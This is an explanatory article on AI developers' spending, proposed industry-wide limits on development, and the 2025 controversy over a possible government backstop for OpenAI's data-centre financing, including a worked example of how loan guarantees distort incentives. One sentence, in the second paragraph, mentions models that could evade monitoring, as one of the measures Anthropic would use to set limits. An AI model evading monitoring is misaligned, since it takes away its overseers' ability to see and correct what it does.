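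The accounts of the two largest developers suggest that spending more on computing gives a company a chance to get ahead but doesn't guarantee it. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent two and a half times as much on research alone as Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure. Yet in the next quarter, Anthropic's revenue was over 70 per cent higher than OpenAI's. Revenue isn't the same as capability, though, and OpenAI's models have improved since.

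In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers slow down by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining performance. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might create new safety risks. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including what the finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring.

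### Who pays if the bet fails

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the company's data-centre financing (Gizmodo, *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?*). A backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Friar soon said the word had "muddied the point". The next day, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). A day later, American officials said they were not considering the idea (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

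In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI had already asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, and to use a defence law to provide grants or loan guarantees. She suspected that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. The White House had not replied by late January 2026, and she wrote to Altman instead, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

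The requests for support are on record, but Warren is inferring that they are part of a deliberate strategy. A tax credit also differs from a guarantee because it makes building cheaper whether or not the project succeeds, while a guarantee pays out only if the project fails.

A government loan guarantee can lead companies to build things that aren't worth building. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has an equal chance of earning $16 billion or $2 billion. On average it earns $9 billion, so it isn't worth building. The owner has $1 billion and needs to borrow the other $9 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders would get back only $2 billion if the project failed, so they would want the full $16 billion if it succeeded. That would leave nothing for the owner. With a guarantee, lenders accept $9 billion either way (ignoring interest). The owner then gains $6 billion or loses $1 billion,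 and so builds the data centre. If it fails, taxpayers pay the remaining $7 billion owed to the lenders.

Expecting a rescue can have the same effect even without a written promise, which is why the phrase "too big to fail" worries critics. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks and argued that failure is a normal part of the technology industry. When a bank fails, depositors may lose access to their money and other banks can fail within days. If OpenAI failed, its users could switch to Claude or Gemini, and its data centres would still exist. But the damage to Oracle, its lenders and other suppliers could be large enough to make politicians want to step in.

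Lenders, at least, don't seem to expect a government rescue. The price of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record high in early December 2026. It should have stayed low if investors believed the government would pay Oracle's debts.
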